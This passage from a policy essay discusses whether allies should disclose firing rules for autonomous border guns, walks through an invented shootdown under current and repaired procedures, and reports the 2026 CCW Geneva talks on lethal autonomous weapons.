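Most of these repairs require governments to disclose firing rules to someone. Publishing the rules reassures allies and their voters, but it also lets an adversary learn how far it can go. Suppose an adversary knows only that a gun will fire on drones that pass a limit somewhere between 0 and 16 km inside the border, with every distance equally likely. If it will accept a one-in-five chance of losing a drone, it will fly 3.2 km in. If the ally publishes the true limit of 8 km, the drone can safely fly almost that far.

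Four cheap flights can find the limit to within a kilometre, however, so secrecy doesn't last long. A lost pilot would also benefit from knowing where the guns fire by themselves. And if the ally also hides its rules from other allies, they can't tell what they are connecting to.

If a government had to publish its profile, public opposition to autonomous weapons might also lead it to describe the rules as stricter than they were. Allies who relied on the published version would then be worse off than if they had read nothing. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

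Partial disclosure looks like the best compromise. The allies could publish the promises that show restraint and share the exact settings only among themselves.

| Subject | Public | Shared among allies |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | A person must approve any shot | How the software recognises them |
| Drones | The gun may fire by itself inside the border | The exact distance |
| Mistakes | The ally will notify the other side at once | Error rates and known faults |
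| Halting | An officer can halt every battery | Codes and procedure |

Sharing settings with 31 governments carries its own risk. Planning papers for the eastern network had already reached a German tabloid by 2026.

The allies already disclose their nuclear guidelines only in part, but secrecy works better for nuclear weapons than for autonomous guns. An adversary cannot find out when an American president would use nuclear weapons by launching a few small attacks and watching what happens. Nuclear guidelines can also be vague because a president will interpret them when the time comes, whereas a gun's software needs an exact number, which somebody can steal or work out from the gun's behaviour.

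### One shootdown under two procedures

This example again uses the border battery and the two Russian airmen in a light aircraft with a dead radio. Here they are over a lake where Russia and the ally draw the border in different places, so each government considers the airspace its own. The times below are invented.

| Time | Today's procedure | Repaired procedure | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
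| 3 seconds | The guns fire and kill both airmen | The guns alert an officer, who has a minute to decide | The airmen probably live |
| 2 minutes | The duty officer telephones the national command; the guns stay on automatic | The guns switch to human approval; allied commands and Washington receive an alert | No second automatic shot |
| 10 minutes | Moscow knows only that it has lost an aircraft | An officer tells the Russian general staff that the guns fired automatically and are holding fire | Moscow has an explanation, which it may not believe |
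| 15 minutes | A Russian rescue helicopter approaches, and the guns may fire at it | An officer recognises the helicopter and holds fire | The helicopter's crew probably live |
| 40 minutes | Washington first hears of the shot | Washington and the ally have been talking for half an hour | More time to prevent a wider clash |
| 3 hours | Ambassadors meet and argue about what happened | Ambassadors meet with the log in front of them | Less argument about the facts |

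If the officer holds fire in the first minute, the incident ends there. The later rows assume that the radar misjudged the aircraft's size, so the guns fired automatically even under the repaired procedure.

The repairs save lives at two points, both times by requiring human approval. The notice and the log help afterwards, though less reliably. The log can show where the aircraft was but not where the border is, and the Russian government would still have to answer at home for the deaths of two airmen.

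The repaired procedure also creates an opening for an attack. An adversary could fly a crewed aircraft towards the battery, wait for the guns to switch to human approval, and send twelve drones at minute five. With one officer approving shots, the guns would stop only two of them. The ally could reduce this danger by halting only the battery that fired or by keeping more officers on call, but the first would increase the risk of a second mistake and the second would require more staff.

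### What the governments agreed in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to spend the next two years working out an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the parties settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

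The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The delegates can start from a set of elements that the expert group adopted by consensus in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the group's final report "significantly watered down".

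The border battery would probably count as an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair explained that the description of these weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A gun that can select and engage targets by itself would therefore count even while its crew was operating it manually.

Some limits that would affect the battery may be dropped. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross objected, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that the draft no longer included a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. It also wanted a ban on weapons designed to target people. Neither rule would clearly have protected the airmen, because a military aircraft is military by nature and the gun's stored profile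 described an aircraft, not a person.

The instrument could still help allies by giving them common terms for their profiles. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". But Russia told the same meeting that each state should choose its own methods of human control. NATO members also disagree among themselves. Turkey said on the record in September that the text creates no new obligations, doesn't require constant direct human control, and should not become the basis for a binding treaty, while France and Germany want some prohibitions.

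Even a binding text would mostly set a minimum standard. Allies with different thresholds could all meet it, as they already meet NATO's principles. The convention also applies to armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about whether a single mistaken shot between countries at peace starts one. The work is scheduled to run until late 2028, but NATO's land command wants its first counter-drone capability on the eastern border in 2027.
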